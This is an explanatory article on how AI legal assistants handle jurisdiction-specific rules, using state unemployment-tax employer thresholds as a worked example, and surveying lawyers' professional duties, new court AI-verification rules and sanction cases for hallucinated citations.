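# Jurisdiction-specific rules as a test of whether AI legal assistants know their limits

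## Local legal rules and how language models answer questions about them

An AI legal assistant uses a large language model, a system trained on text to predict what comes next, to answer legal questions, find authorities and draft documents. Many of the questions lawyers ask it depend on where the client is. A *local rule* is a legal requirement in a particular state, city or court that differs from the one most places follow. An assistant that gives the usual answer will get such a rule wrong, often in the same confident prose it uses when it is right. A lawyer who passes that answer on still owes the client a duty of competence, which requires the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation the matter needs. Questions about local rules therefore test whether an assistant states the law correctly and whether it gives any sign when it does not.

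### The layers of American law

People in the United States are subject to the laws of several governments at once. Congress and the federal agencies make federal law, which applies nationwide and overrides conflicting state law. Each state has its own constitution, legislature, agencies and courts, and state law covers most of the everyday legal matters of families and small businesses, such as contracts, property, divorce and wills. Cities and counties add ordinances, such as a minimum wage higher than the state's. Courts set rules for the papers people file with them, such as page limits and deadlines. American lawyers call these "local rules", but *court rules* is a clearer name. At the lowest level, a single judge may issue a standing order, a set of instructions for every case before that judge, so requirements may differ even between judges in the same building.

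When states disagree, lawyers call the rule most states follow the *majority rule* and those only a few follow *minority rules*. These labels indicate how many states follow a rule and don't make it binding. A court in a minority state applies its own state's law and looks to other states for guidance only if that law leaves the question open.

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) is a collection of 162 tasks for testing legal reasoning in language models. The paper describes how American lawyers usually work through a problem by spotting the issue, recalling the rule, applying it to the facts and reaching a conclusion. It adds that the rule may differ between California and New York. A lawyer or a model can apply the wrong state's rule without error, so a mistake about the rule is hard to detect from the steps that follow.

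### Who counts as an employer

Unemployment insurance pays weekly benefits to people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own, and a tax on employers' payrolls funds most of it. A business owner needs to know whether the law counts her as an employer. Under the *Internal Revenue Code*, a business is an employer for the federal tax if, in this calendar year or the last, it paid wages of $1,500 or more in any quarter, or had at least one person at work for some part of a day in each of 20 different weeks. The usual shorthand, "20 weeks or $1,500", leaves out that an hour's work on one day is enough to make a week count. Farms and private households have separate tests.

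States run their own programs alongside the federal tax. These programs are based on federal law, but state employees administer them under state law, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *State Law Information*. Employers get a credit against the federal tax for what they pay into an approved state fund, which gives every state a reason to keep its program federally approved. Hariri and Ho (2025), who tested language models on these state laws in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, note that many state provisions are modeled on the federal statute. They describe the same pattern in other fields, where states borrow a shared text for consistency but remain free to tailor it. State laws can differ because a legislature lowers the threshold to cover the smallest employers, or keeps old wording when the model changes. Even identical sentences can come to mean different things, because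 each state's courts have the last word on what its own statutes mean.

Hariri and Ho reprint the first rows of a 2023 Labor Department table of states whose definition of "employer" differs from the federal one. The table gives the threshold as "Any time" for Alaska, "1 employee" for Arkansas and "Over $100" for California. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2026), which gives the law as of January 2026, has the same threshold for California and still has none for Alaska. Its Arkansas entry is fuller, requiring one employee for ten or more days in a calendar year. An Arkansas shop that hired one helper for a week would therefore count as an employer under the shorter entry but not the fuller one.

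In the 2026 list, 29 of the 50 states use the rule of 20 weeks or $1,500. The other 21 include California, New York, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and ten of the 21 cover employers of any size.

For example, a pottery studio has one helper, who works twelve Saturdays between October and December 2026 and is paid $110 at the end of each. The studio has had no other staff that year or the year before. It pays $1,320 in wages for the quarter, spread over twelve weeks. Whether the law counts the studio as an employer depends on where it is located.

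| Law | Test in January 2026 | Is the studio an employer? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal tax | 20 weeks, or $1,500 in a quarter | No |
| Texas | 20 weeks, or $1,500 in a quarter | No |
| Massachusetts | 13 weeks, or $1,500 in a quarter | No, but one more Saturday would change that |
| Oregon | 18 weeks, or $1,000 in a quarter | Yes |
| Arkansas | One employee for 10 or more days in the year | Yes |
| California | Over $100 in a quarter | Yes, from the first payday |
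| Alaska | Any size | Yes |

Suppose the studio is in California, and the owner asks an assistant whether she has to pay state unemployment tax. The generic answer is no, but she became an employer on the first Saturday, when her payroll passed $100, according to the California Employment Development Department's *California Employer's Guide* (2026). She then had 15 days to register and 20 days to report the new hire, so she had missed both deadlines before the fourth Saturday.

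Excluding income tax, the state payroll taxes on $1,320 are $63.36. This consists of $44.88 for unemployment insurance (3.4%, the rate for new employers), $1.32 for employment training (0.1%) and $17.16 for disability insurance (1.3%, which she should have withheld from the helper's pay). According to a penalty chart from the California Employment Development Department (2026), late payment adds 15%, or about $9.50, and an intentional failure to register adds $100 for each unreported employee. Interest is also due.

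These sums are small because a business below the federal threshold pays less than $1,500 a quarter in wages, or less than $6,000 a year, and at new-employer rates the three taxes on that come to less than $288. The missed returns and the hours spent putting the account in order probably cost more than the tax. She is also unlikely to get relief by showing what the assistant told her, because the advice did not come from the department. California may excuse an employer who reasonably relied on the department's own written advice, under a provision that the legal database Counsel Stack publishes as *California § 1233*.

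### Recall and retrieval

A language model can answer the studio owner from *recall*, using what it learned in training without looking anything up. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts text well. The result is more like a set of tendencies than a stored copy of the California code that the model could consult. For a question about the employer test, the federal wording, which 29 states share, is an obvious candidate for a likely answer. Naming California in the question makes $100 more likely, by an amount that depends on how much Californian material was in the model's training data. The answer also has no date to show when the law it reflects was in force.

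With *retrieval*, a program searches a collection of legal texts and gives the language model the passages it finds, along with the question. Hariri and Ho built a typical system. It splits each section of the state codes into pieces of at most 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words). A second model, called an embedding model, turns the question and each piece into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program scores each piece by multiplying its list by the question's list, entry by entry, and adding up the products. It then takes the five highest-scoring pieces and gives the language model the full sections they came from, with their titles and web addresses.

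Hariri and Ho give the example of a question about whether Alaska defines "employer" differently from federal law. The search brought up the definitions section of the Alaska Statutes, which the Alaska Department of Labor's *Appeals Guide* quotes. Under that section, having one or more individuals at work "for some portion of a day" in the year is enough to count as an employer. The question is much easier for a model to answer with that text in its input than from recall.

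A model that searches for legal text can use the relevant sentence only if the search finds it. Statutes that derive from a common source are hard to tell apart by meaning. For example, the federal, Alaska, California and Colorado definitions all contain nearly the same phrase about some portion of a day. The collection being searched may also include unreliable pages. A citation does not prove that the model searched, since it can also produce citations from memory.

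### Four kinds of wrong answer

An assistant might tell the studio owner that a California appeals court has exempted occasional weekend helpers, and give a case name and volume number, when no court decided such a case. This would be a *fabricated authority*, meaning a cited case, statute or quotation that does not exist. It is the easiest failure to catch, because a search for the citation in a case database finds nothing.

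That search does not catch *misused authority*, which means citing a real case or statute for something it does not support. Section 675 of California's Unemployment Insurance Code exists, and the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 675* sets the threshold at wages above $100 in any quarter. If an answer cites section 675 for a 20-week requirement, someone has to read the section to catch the error. Hariri and Ho found a milder version, in which a model gave the correct yes or no but cited the wrong section as proof. They also report that one of Google's older Gemini models gave Colorado's threshold as 20 days and the federal one as 20 weeks, although both statutes require 20 days in 20 different weeks, in almost the same words.

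A reviewer who reads the cited text may still miss a *wrong-jurisdiction error*, which means stating one place's law as if it governed another. If the assistant answers "20 weeks or $1,500" and cites the federal statute, it has reported a real law correctly. The answer is useful to the owner, who needs to know whether she owes federal unemployment tax (she does not), but it does not give California's rule. People make this mistake too. *California Payroll Tax Requirements*, a guide from the payroll software vendor TaxBandits, gives $1,500 in a quarter or 20 weeks as the conditions for owing California's own unemployment tax. A retrieval system that searches the open web could easily pick up that guide and repeat the error, with a citation that looks local because "California" is in the title. To catch the error, a reviewer has to check whose law the source describes and whether the source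 has authority to state it.

The remaining failure is *out-of-date law*, in which a rule comes from the right jurisdiction but is no longer current. J. J. Keller's *Who are employers* (2025), a compliance publisher's copy of a federal regulation, still has a test of four or more employees for 1970 and later years, although the statute now requires one. Someone who read only the regulation would conclude that a shop with three full-time workers owes no federal unemployment tax. Checking the citation would not reveal the error, because the citation is accurate. The reviewer has to check whether the governing statute has changed since the regulation was written. California's $100 rule, by contrast, is in a section that the legislature last amended in 1971, so a recent change cannot explain a wrong answer about it.

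### What knowing one's limits looks like

A tester can observe what an assistant does without settling whether a program can know anything about itself. Suppose a user asks only whether a small business with one part-time helper must pay unemployment tax. A careful assistant asks which state the business is in and which year the question concerns. It should probably also ask what the helper does, since household work has different thresholds. The federal threshold is $1,000 in quarterly cash wages, and the California Employment Development Department's *Employers payroll tax account registration* gives thresholds of $750 and $1,000. An assistant that answers without asking can at least say that it is giving the federal test and that about two in five states use a different one. Asking for the jurisdiction and date, or saying which ones the answer covers, is called *scoping*.

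The assistant can also name what it checked precisely enough for a lawyer to verify it, such as "section 675, as in force in January 2026" rather than "California law". When it has no adequate basis for an answer, it can decline to give one, which is called *abstention*. It can also abstain on only part of a question. For example, an assistant that cannot find Nevada's current threshold can still give the federal answer and leave the Nevada part open.

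An assistant can be too cautious. If an owner has already said that she is in California and pays a helper $110 every Saturday, the assistant should answer yes and give her the section number and the 15-day deadline. Asking again for her state, or telling her only to consult a lawyer, is also a failure, though a less dangerous one.

Local rules are good material for testing this behavior partly because people can check the answers. The U.S. Department of Labor publishes its comparison of state laws every year, though it warns that the summary is not an official interpretation and refers readers to the laws themselves for the full text. The answers also vary by state, so one question provides fifty test items. An assistant that replied "20 weeks or $1,500" for every state would score 29 out of 50 with no knowledge of any particular state's law. It would be wrong in the other 21 states, so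 a lawyer in Sacramento would learn very little from an average over all fifty.

The definition of an employer for state unemployment tax is an unusually convenient local rule because it comes down to a number or two, which federal officials collect. A judge's standing order on page limits, by contrast, may exist only as a file on one court's website, and an assistant that gets the unemployment tax rule right for all fifty states may never have been exposed to it.

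## What lawyers' professional duties require when they use AI

The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national organization of lawyers, publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct. The Model Rules bind lawyers only once a state adopts them, which the highest court in most states has done, often with changes. A lawyer can lose her license for breaking her state's rules, face penalties from judges for what she files, and be sued by clients over careless advice, whatever software she used.

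### The Model Rules when a local rule is at stake

Suppose the owner of the California pottery studio takes her question to a lawyer. The lawyer asks an AI assistant, gets the answer "20 weeks or $1,500", and tells the owner she owes no state unemployment tax.

Rule 1.1 requires only the competence "reasonably necessary" for the work. The lawyer did not have to know California's threshold in advance, because the official comments to the rule allow lawyers to take on unfamiliar subjects if they study them. Not every mistake breaches the rule. But the comments also call for lawyers to research the law using the methods of competent practitioners, and to give more attention where more is at stake. Section 675 of the Unemployment Insurance Code takes a few minutes to find and read, so skipping it is hard to justify even with so little tax at stake.

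Comment 8 to the rule says lawyers should keep up with changes in the law and its practice, "including the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology", a phrase the ABA added in 2012. One of those risks is that an AI assistant will give the majority rule when the client's state follows a minority rule. A lawyer who doesn't know this can happen has no particular reason to check which state's law the answer reflects.

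Rule 1.4, on communication, requires a lawyer to consult the client about how to pursue her goals and to explain enough for her to make informed decisions. The lawyer, as well as the assistant, is therefore responsible for making clear which jurisdictions the advice covers. If the studio owner is thinking of opening a second studio in Oregon, the lawyer needs to tell her that the advice covers only California.

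Rule 3.3 requires candor toward a court or other tribunal. A lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement of law, and she must correct a material one she has already made. She must also disclose authority "in the controlling jurisdiction" that she knows to be directly adverse to her client, if the other side has not. So if the studio owner contests a tax bill before a California judge, a lawyer who has read section 675 cannot leave it out and argue from the federal statute. The rule's weakness is that both duties depend on what the lawyer knows. If she believed the assistant and never opened the California code, she has not knowingly misstated the law and knows of no adverse authority to disclose, so her failure is one of competence.

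Under the supervision rules, 5.1 and 5.3, managers of a law firm must make reasonable efforts to have measures in place so that its lawyers, and the people who help them, work to professional standards. In 2012 the ABA changed the title of Rule 5.3 from nonlawyer "assistants" to nonlawyer "assistance", and the rule's comments now discuss outside services, including internet-based ones. In an advisory, the State Bar of California (2026) told managers to provide policies, training and oversight for generative AI. A policy of "check the output" may not be enough for local rules, because a paralegal could follow it by confirming that the federal statute exists and contains the words quoted, and still send the client the wrong state's test.

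Rule 5.5 forbids lawyers to practice in a state in violation of its licensing rules. It makes exceptions for temporary work, such as when the matter is reasonably related to the lawyer's practice at home or when a local lawyer takes an active part. An assistant that writes fluently about all fifty states makes it easy to go beyond those exceptions without noticing, and a lawyer who does so violates the rule even if the assistant's answer is correct. Suppose a Texas lawyer has a longstanding client who opens a studio in California. The lawyer may be able to advise on it under an exception, but she still owes the client competent advice about California law. If the assistant wrongly gives "20 weeks or $1,500" as California's test, she could easily miss the error because that is the test in Texas.

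### Rule 11 and the reasonable inquiry

Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11, anyone who presents a paper to a federal trial court in a civil case certifies that its legal contentions are warranted by existing law or by a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law. The certification rests on what the person knows and believes after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", so sincere belief alone is not enough. A lawyer who trusted an AI assistant and made no inquiry can breach Rule 11 without breaching Rule 3.3.

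The rule doesn't mention AI, but it covers wrong-jurisdiction errors quite well. Federal courts often must apply state law, as when citizens of different states sue each other over a contract. If California's courts have rejected the majority rule on a point, a brief that presents the majority rule as California law has no basis in existing law, however many real cases from other states it cites. The lawyer could openly ask the court to adopt the majority rule, but only if she knows that California differs.

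### What Formal Opinion 512 says about checking

In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, its first on generative AI (systems that produce text or other content on request). The committee's opinions are advice about the Model Rules and do not bind state authorities. Under Opinion 512, lawyers need a reasonable, up-to-date understanding of what the AI tool they use can and cannot do, but they need not become experts in AI.

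The committee said that how much a lawyer must check a tool's output depends on the tool and the task. Relying on the output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review" could violate Rule 1.1. In the committee's main example, a lawyer who has a tool summarize many long contracts need not read every contract if she has already compared the tool's summaries of a smaller set with the documents and found them accurate. The committee added that a tool designed for legal work, or one used for a narrow task such as generating ideas, may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer's experience with it gives her good reason to trust it.

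The committee was stricter about court papers. Lawyers must review the AI output, including its analysis and citations, and correct any errors before filing. The errors the committee lists include misstatements of law and failure to include controlling authority. An assistant could cite ten real cases from ten states and describe each one accurately but omit the California decision that controls the outcome, and checking the ten citations would not reveal the omission.

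Under the opinion, if a client asks whether a lawyer used AI, she must tell them. She should also consult the client when the output will influence a significant decision in the matter. She may not rely on the tool alone to give legal advice. If she bills by the hour, she can charge for the time she spends reviewing the tool's output, so the client may pay for the checking.

The committee did not address whether experience with a tool in one state counts in another. In the contract example, the lawyer tests the same kind of documents she will rely on. A lawyer who has used an assistant for two years on Texas employment law has no comparable sample of its work on California law.

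Formal Opinion 517 (2025), a later opinion on discrimination in jury selection, also touches on AI. A lawyer who uses software to rank potential jurors should understand in general terms how it ranks them, and may not follow the rankings if doing so would unlawfully exclude a juror. Whether an exclusion is unlawful depends partly on the state, because California, Washington and some others restrict these exclusions more tightly than the federal Constitution does.

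### The duties are themselves local rules

California's version of Rule 1.1 forbids incompetent work only when it is intentional, reckless, grossly negligent or repeated. Carelessly relying on one wrong AI answer might therefore violate Model Rule 1.1 but not California's version, although the client could still sue for malpractice. In a pending court case, Model Rule 8.5 generally applies the conduct rules of the place where the court sits, so a lawyer who appears in two states may have to meet two standards.

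Rules written with AI in mind vary more and change faster. In early 2026, several of Florida's judicial circuits, the regional divisions of its trial courts, ordered filers to disclose any use of AI and certify that their papers were accurate. Chief Justice Carlos Muñiz described the result as a "patchwork" in the Supreme Court of Florida's *Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026). On May 28, in case No. SC2026-0673, the court amended statewide rule 2.515 so that everyone who signs a filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". It also barred lower state courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements, though federal judges in Florida can still set theirs. Both changes took effect on June 15. The Eighteenth Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Administrative Order No. 26-24* (2026) then rescinded No. 26-10, the AI order the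 circuit had issued only months before. An assistant that learned of order 26-10 in training, or found an old copy on the web, could tell a lawyer to comply with a requirement that no longer exists.

In June, a month after Florida's change, the Supreme Court of Texas proposed a similar one. Under its *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026), anyone signing a filing would represent that they have read it and verified that it is accurate, and in particular that none of its citations, quotations or holdings are made up. Florida's rule lists possible sanctions without ranking them, whereas the Texas draft would require judges to keep any sanction proportionate and to try milder ones before striking a filing or dismissing a case, or explain why those would not be enough. The court took comments until September 1 and expected the rule to take effect on October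 1, but it reserved the right to change the wording. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), a paper from October, still described the rule as a proposal. A lawyer filing in Texas therefore needs to work from the court's final order rather than the June draft.

California plans to amend the official comments to its conduct rules. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would add a comment to Rule 3.3 extending the duty of candor to verifying, before submission, that no cited authority is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context". The comment period for the current draft closed on August 6. The changes need the California Supreme Court's approval, and in October Demir also listed them as proposed. Lawyers already have the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial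 Intelligence* (2026), which replaced a 2023 version and now covers agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks without a prompt for each step.

Under a separate requirement already in force, California courts must adopt policies on generative AI that deal with fabricated output, as Demir notes. Those policies, which fall under rule 10.430 of the California Rules of Court, govern how judges and court staff use AI and do not specify what lawyers must certify.

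New York's Part 161 requires lawyers and other people who use AI in the state's courts to understand what the technology can and cannot do, and to make sure that their submissions are accurate and free of fictitious authority (Black, 2026, *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*).

Federal courts also differ. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered making lawyers certify that a human had reviewed any AI-generated text for accuracy. An article in the Texas Lawbook objected that existing rules already covered the problem and that the certificate could cause side disputes about AI use. The court dropped the plan in 2024. But on November 20, 2026, the Tenth Circuit, based in Denver, posted a rule for filings prepared with AI (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). Filers will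 have to certify that a human verified all cited authorities and quotations. The draft rule also covered legal analysis, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report.

| Where | Status | What the filer or lawyer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Florida state courts | In force since June 15, 2026 | Represent that cited authorities exist and are accurately cited |
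| New York state courts | Adopted by June 2026 | If using AI, understand its limits and file nothing inaccurate or fictitious |
| Texas state courts | Still a proposal in October 2026 | Represent that she has verified the filing's accuracy |
| California tribunals | Still a proposal in October 2026 | Verify that no authority is fabricated, misstated or out of context |
| Tenth Circuit | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | If using AI, certify human verification of authorities and quotations |

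This table leaves out the rules of lower courts. Two county courts in Oklahoma adopted their own verification rules, with penalties, in November 2026, according to Focal News' *Oklahoma and Canadian County Courts Impose New AI Verification Rules* (2026). Oklahoma is in the Tenth Circuit, so a lawyer in Oklahoma City may soon have to follow one AI rule in county court and another on a federal appeal. In Texas, one federal trial court planned to require all litigants to verify AI-generated content, and another adopted a rule under which lawyers certify AI use on the first page of a brief, according to JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*. "Do I have to disclose that I used AI in this filing?" would be a good test question for an assistant, because the answer depends on the court and sometimes on the date.

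These rules mostly target fabricated authority. A brief could quote the federal employer test word for word but present it as the test for a state tax. Because the statute exists and the citation is accurate, the brief would arguably satisfy the new clause in Florida's rule, though the signer also represents that there are "good grounds" for the document, which may be untrue. The Texas draft has the broader phrase about verifying accuracy, but an accompanying comment excludes disputes over the "interpretation, application, or persuasive force of existing authorities". California's phrase "taken out of context" fits the error best. Elsewhere, lawyers and judges would probably have to rely on the older duties of competence and reasonable inquiry.

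### England and Wales

In June 2025 two senior judges of the High Court in London decided *Ayinde v Haringey* together with a second case. In *Ayinde*, a housing dispute with a London council, a barrister's written arguments cited five cases that did not exist. The barrister also wrote that the Housing Act required the council to provide temporary housing during a review, when the Act only allowed it to. In the second case, a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist.

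The judges held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check it against authoritative sources, such as the government's legislation database and the National Archives' collection of judgments, before using it in their work. The duty extends to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, which the judges compared to being responsible for a trainee's work. It is broader than the American signing rules because it covers advice to clients as well as court papers. No signing rule would apply to the California lawyer who advised the studio owner, because she filed nothing, but the *Ayinde* duty would have required her to look at the statute.

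The judges called on the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers to act, and warned that courts would ask in future cases whether they had. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, updated its guidance on generative AI later in 2025. The judiciary also revised its guidance for judges that year. It cautions that chatbots' descriptions of the law often draw heavily on American law, which is the wrong jurisdiction for English courts. English lawyers do not generally have to disclose that they used AI. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on court procedure, set up a working group in 2025 to consider whether rules should govern the use of AI in preparing court documents.

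### How much checking is enough

People read these duties in three ways. On a strict reading, a lawyer must check every proposition an assistant supplies. On a proportionate reading, the amount of checking depends on the risk and on how reliable the tool has proved to be. Some also argue that a lawyer falls short of her duty if she doesn't use a good tool. Current American law seems to take the strict approach to authorities cited to a court and the proportionate approach to most other work. It contains no general duty to use AI.

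*Ayinde* comes closest to the strict reading. The signing rules also support it, at least for citations. Under Florida's rule, a signer vouches for the "good grounds" of a document only to the best of her knowledge and belief, but the clause about authorities has no such qualification. The Texas draft has the same structure. Read literally, a lawyer would violate both by citing a fabricated case, even if she had used an excellent tool and had every reason to trust it. One Texas judge's order, published by Texas Courts, similarly treats the reason for an AI system's fabrications as irrelevant to practice in that court.

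California's first draft, from March 2026, was stricter still. It provided that a lawyer using technology "must independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment" (reproduced by lcbackerblog, 2026). The headline of LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) shows how people in the field understood it. The drafting committee revised the text after public comments. According to the State Bar of California's summary, the June version calls for professional judgment about inputs and outputs, but limits verification to authorities that the lawyer cites to courts, clients or others. The revision seems sensible, because a lawyer may discard most of the counterarguments an assistant suggests, and verifying the discarded ones would protect nobody.

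The argument for strictness is that one of the two possible mistakes is much worse than the other. Demir points out that a wrong authority can end up in a filing, while an unnecessary refusal by the system means one extra lookup for the lawyer. But a duty that applies only to citations doesn't cover every error about local rules. A lawyer could verify every authority in a letter and still miss its one false sentence, "You don't need to register with the state," because that sentence cites nothing.

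The proportionate reading has better support in the general texts. Rule 1.1 requires what is "reasonably necessary", Rule 11 requires an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances", and Opinion 512 makes the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. This reading also matches how lawyers supervise people, since partners don't reread every case behind a trusted associate's memo. The difficulty is knowing how reliable a tool is. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17% to 33% in commercial legal research tools. At 17%, and assuming that errors are independent, a lawyer who relied on ten answers would have an 84% chance of at least one error. Today's tools may well do better, but even at a 2% error rate, a brief resting on twenty propositions would have a one-in-three chance of containing a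 mistake.

A lawyer who tests an assistant herself can easily overestimate its reliability. If she checks 30 answers and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. Even that estimate assumes the 30 questions resemble the ones she will ask later. If they all came from the 29 states that use the federal employer test, an assistant that applied only that test would get a perfect score but be wrong about California every time. Proportionate checking therefore depends on evidence of the assistant's reliability in the client's own jurisdiction. Where a lawyer has no such evidence and the advice depends on a local rule, even the proportionate reading of her duty requires her to consult the current text of the law.

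The argument for a duty to use AI starts from the word "benefits" in Comment 8. In Opinion 512, the committee thought it conceivable that lawyers would eventually have to use generative AI to do certain tasks competently, and compared it with email and computerized legal research, which were also once optional. For now, it asked only that lawyers know about the relevant tools and make an informed choice about using them. Local rules are one of the better arguments for going further, because a Texas lawyer working from memory might give the studio owner the wrong test, and an assistant that searched the California code could correct her. Software can also help check AI output. When Demir accepted a model's choice of legal holding only if a second model agreed, the number of wrong citations fell by half.

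Still, none of the rules described here requires lawyers to use AI for research. A duty to use a "good tool" would need an accepted way to tell which tools are good for which state. It would also have to allow for confidentiality, since some tools retain what lawyers type into them, and for the budgets of lawyers who practice alone. A lawyer who can reach the right California answer by reading section 675 herself has met the duty of competence.

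## What court sanctions for AI errors show and what they miss

Judges have been sanctioning lawyers since 2023 for filing AI output that nobody had checked. Their decisions are the largest public record of AI errors in legal work. They are good evidence about invented cases but much weaker evidence about errors in local rules, because a judge can punish only an error that someone has noticed.

### The Charlotin database

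Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher who teaches at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the best-known list of these decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*. "Hallucination" is the usual word for false or invented AI output. He began the list in April 2025 after noticing how little data existed on the problem, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction.

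Charlotin includes a decision if the court discussed AI use in more than a passing remark and found, or implied, that a party had relied on hallucinated material. He leaves out mere allegations, with some exceptions at his discretion. He does not try to count every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

The list had 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It reached 1,455 on May 17, 2026. In October Demir gave the total as 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. By November 23 it was 2,334.

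New cases seem to be arriving more slowly. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth as of late November, a fall from about four a day in the summer to about two. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools, but some of the fall may come from delays in adding decisions to the list. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years, but the list had only 712 when 2025 ended. Charlotin seems to have found more than 200 older decisions since then, so the count for this autumn will probably rise too.

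The errors may also be changing. Demir found that in 933 of the 2,203 matters (42%), someone cited a real authority for something it did not support. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) fined a lawyer $2,500 for a reply brief, written largely or entirely with AI, that contained quotations and assertions the cited cases did not support. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the court's observation that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or misstatements of law.

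### Who gets caught

Most of the American cases involve people who represent themselves. In June 2026, when the database had 1,058 cases from the United States, UNC Law Library reported that about 60% involved self-represented people and 40% involved lawyers. The gap is wider in Britain, where Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, classes 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents as involving self-represented people and 18% as involving lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out that people without lawyers are also the least equipped to spot a fake citation, because they lack access to commercial legal databases.

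*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, by Stanford's Riana Pfefferkorn, gives the most detailed breakdown of the lawyers involved. She took the American cases in Charlotin's database from June 2023 to early October 2025, excluded 160 that involved self-represented people, and read the court orders in the remaining 114. The lawyers came from 129 firms and other offices: 65 solo practices, 51 firms of 2 to 25 lawyers, 11 larger firms, and 2 government offices. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 64 cases and the defendant in 35.

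Only 34 of the 114 cases identified the AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of those, but six involved tools from Westlaw and three involved tools from Lexis, the two big legal research services, so users of paid products made for lawyers also got into trouble.

The firm sizes don't show that small firms are careless, because most American law firms are small and would dominate the sample even if every firm made mistakes at the same rate. Large firms also tend to have junior lawyers and librarians who check citations before a brief is filed, so their AI tools could make just as many errors without a judge seeing them. Lee similarly warns that his British percentages do not establish comparative rates of error.

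### From Mata to Farris

*Mata v. Avianca*, decided in June 2023, was the first high-profile case. A passenger's lawyers opposed an airline's motion to dismiss his injury claim with a brief that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that they had acted in bad faith. He wrote, "A fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Under Rule 11, he imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

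The lawyer who did the research in *Mata* was working outside his usual court. He had filed the suit in state court, but the airline had it moved to a federal court where he was not licensed to practice, according to Above the Law (2023). A colleague signed the papers while he continued the research. The lawyers also said their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Lawyers in that position have more reason to ask a chatbot about unfamiliar law and are less likely to notice a wrong answer.

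In April 2026, the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, dealt with a brief drafted with AI that contained no invented cases. The defendant in *United States v. Farris* (2026) had pleaded guilty to drug charges and was appealing an increase in his sentence for leading others. His court-appointed lawyer had a staff member upload documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI system, to produce a first draft, and then worked on the draft for six hours. The judges' first clue that AI had been used was the name of the file the lawyer submitted, "CoCounsel Skill Results".

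The authorities the judges questioned all existed, but the brief included three false quotations from them. It also misdescribed two of the court's own decisions. In one, the court had upheld a similar increase, but the brief said the court had reversed it. In the other, the court had ruled on a narrow question about how to count participants, which was unrelated to this appeal.

The judges held that citing real authorities did not excuse the lawyer, because competence and candor required him to verify what he filed. He had also breached his duty to supervise under Rule 5.3 by leaving the AI draft to staff. The judges refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline, although he had practiced for 40 years without being disciplined. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

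### The Ohio and Delaware rulings

Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer, on November 24, 2026. Wilson had sued the city of Cleveland for a client, and the case moved to federal court. In 2025 the city reported that her brief contained false quotations and four cases that did not exist. The judge ordered her to produce the four cases, and she filed 1,395 pages of other cases. At a hearing she offered three more substitutes before admitting that she had used AI and could not find the originals. The judge also found that she had misrepresented seven real cases, and fined her $7,500.

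The four fake citations were only part of the reason for the lawyer's suspension. The local bar association's complaint covered five client matters. In one of them, a dispute over a roof, her clients won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her. She owed a total of more than $647,000, of which the AI penalty was barely 1%, and she had paid none of it by the time of her disciplinary hearing. A lawyer with an otherwise clean record who cited four invented cases and admitted it immediately would almost certainly face a milder penalty.

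The Delaware ruling, also from November 2026, concerned who was responsible for a shared filing. A federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had violated rules of professional conduct through a brief containing AI-generated authorities, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge issued $3,000 sanctions against two of them. The third was local counsel, a lawyer based where the court sits who joins a case run by lawyers from elsewhere. He said he had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility for its errors, and the judge did not fine him.

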